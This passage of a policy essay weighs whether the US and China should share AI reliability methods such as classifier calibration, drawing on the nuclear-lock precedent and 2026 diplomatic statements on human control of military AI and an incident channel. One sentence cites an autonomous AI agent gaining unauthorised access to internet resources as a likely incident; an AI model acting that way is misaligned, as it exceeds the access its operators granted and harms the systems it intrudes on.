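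The other argument is that a rival's accidents endanger the sharer. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

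Calibration easily meets the condition of simplicity, but it affects use differently from a nuclear lock. A lock acts only when somebody tries to use a weapon without authority, and it doesn't make the warhead more destructive or accurate. A calibrated classifier informs every decision in which commanders use it, including those the rival that shared the method would most like to go wrong. The closest nuclear parallel is that a state with reliable locks might keep more of its weapons ready for use because it worries less about losing control of them.

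Increased use can cancel out the gain in safety. In the drone example, calibration cut the trusting commander's unchecked errors from 54 to 18 per 1,000 pictures. If the rival then used the classifier on four times as many vehicles, it would make 72 such errors for every 54 it made before. Total accidents fall only if use less than triples. How much use would grow depends on the rival's military doctrine, number of drones and willingness to take risks, which accuracy and calibration scores don't measure.

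The argument from shared danger is therefore strongest for systems that a rival already uses heavily and trusts too much, and for systems, such as early warning, whose failure could start a war by mistake. Better warning software would also help the rival detect a real attack, but that should worry only a state that depends on surprise. The argument is weakest for new weapons that the rival has hesitated to deploy because it doesn't trust them.

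### What the United States and China have said

Public statements on AI by the US and Chinese governments since May 2026 mention sharing ways to test models, but they don't name any method for making a system more reliable. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

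The first plan for shared practices in 2026 dealt with misuse. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during a summit in Beijing in May that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said he did not think China would be discussing this with the United States if China were ahead. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them around the world, which would make the sharing one-way and dependent on the American lead.

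In September, after a summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which otherwise nearly match, and neither mentions safety methods. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House planned for the dialogue to meet by November.

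The clearest reference to sharing came on 10 November, when Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues' account suggests that the difficulty of such an exchange would depend on what was shared. Protocols, such as when to test a model and who should see the results, would be easier to share. Methods for finding out the most that a model can do would be harder, because they may help the other side get more out of its own models.

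The presidents met in Shenzhen about a week later. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this. The Straits Times' report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions no exchange of testing practices. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

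Requiring a person to be involved makes calibration more important, because that person needs to know when to overrule the machine. It may also make calibration easier to abuse. In the drone example, an officer who approves all 500 high-confidence labels at a glance is involved in every decision and still lets 18 errors through. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Accurate confidence figures would give commanders better grounds for relying on the machine, but would also make them more tempted to do so.

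The US and Chinese governments may share the most about reliability through their planned AI incident channel. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

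Opinions differ on how much further the talks could go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to hold talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

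Notifying a rival of a failure passes on no capability directly, because it transfers no method, but it does disclose a weakness. If one side reports that its software misread a type of aircraft in heavy rain, the other side can reassure itself about that incident, but it also learns when to fly that aircraft. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.
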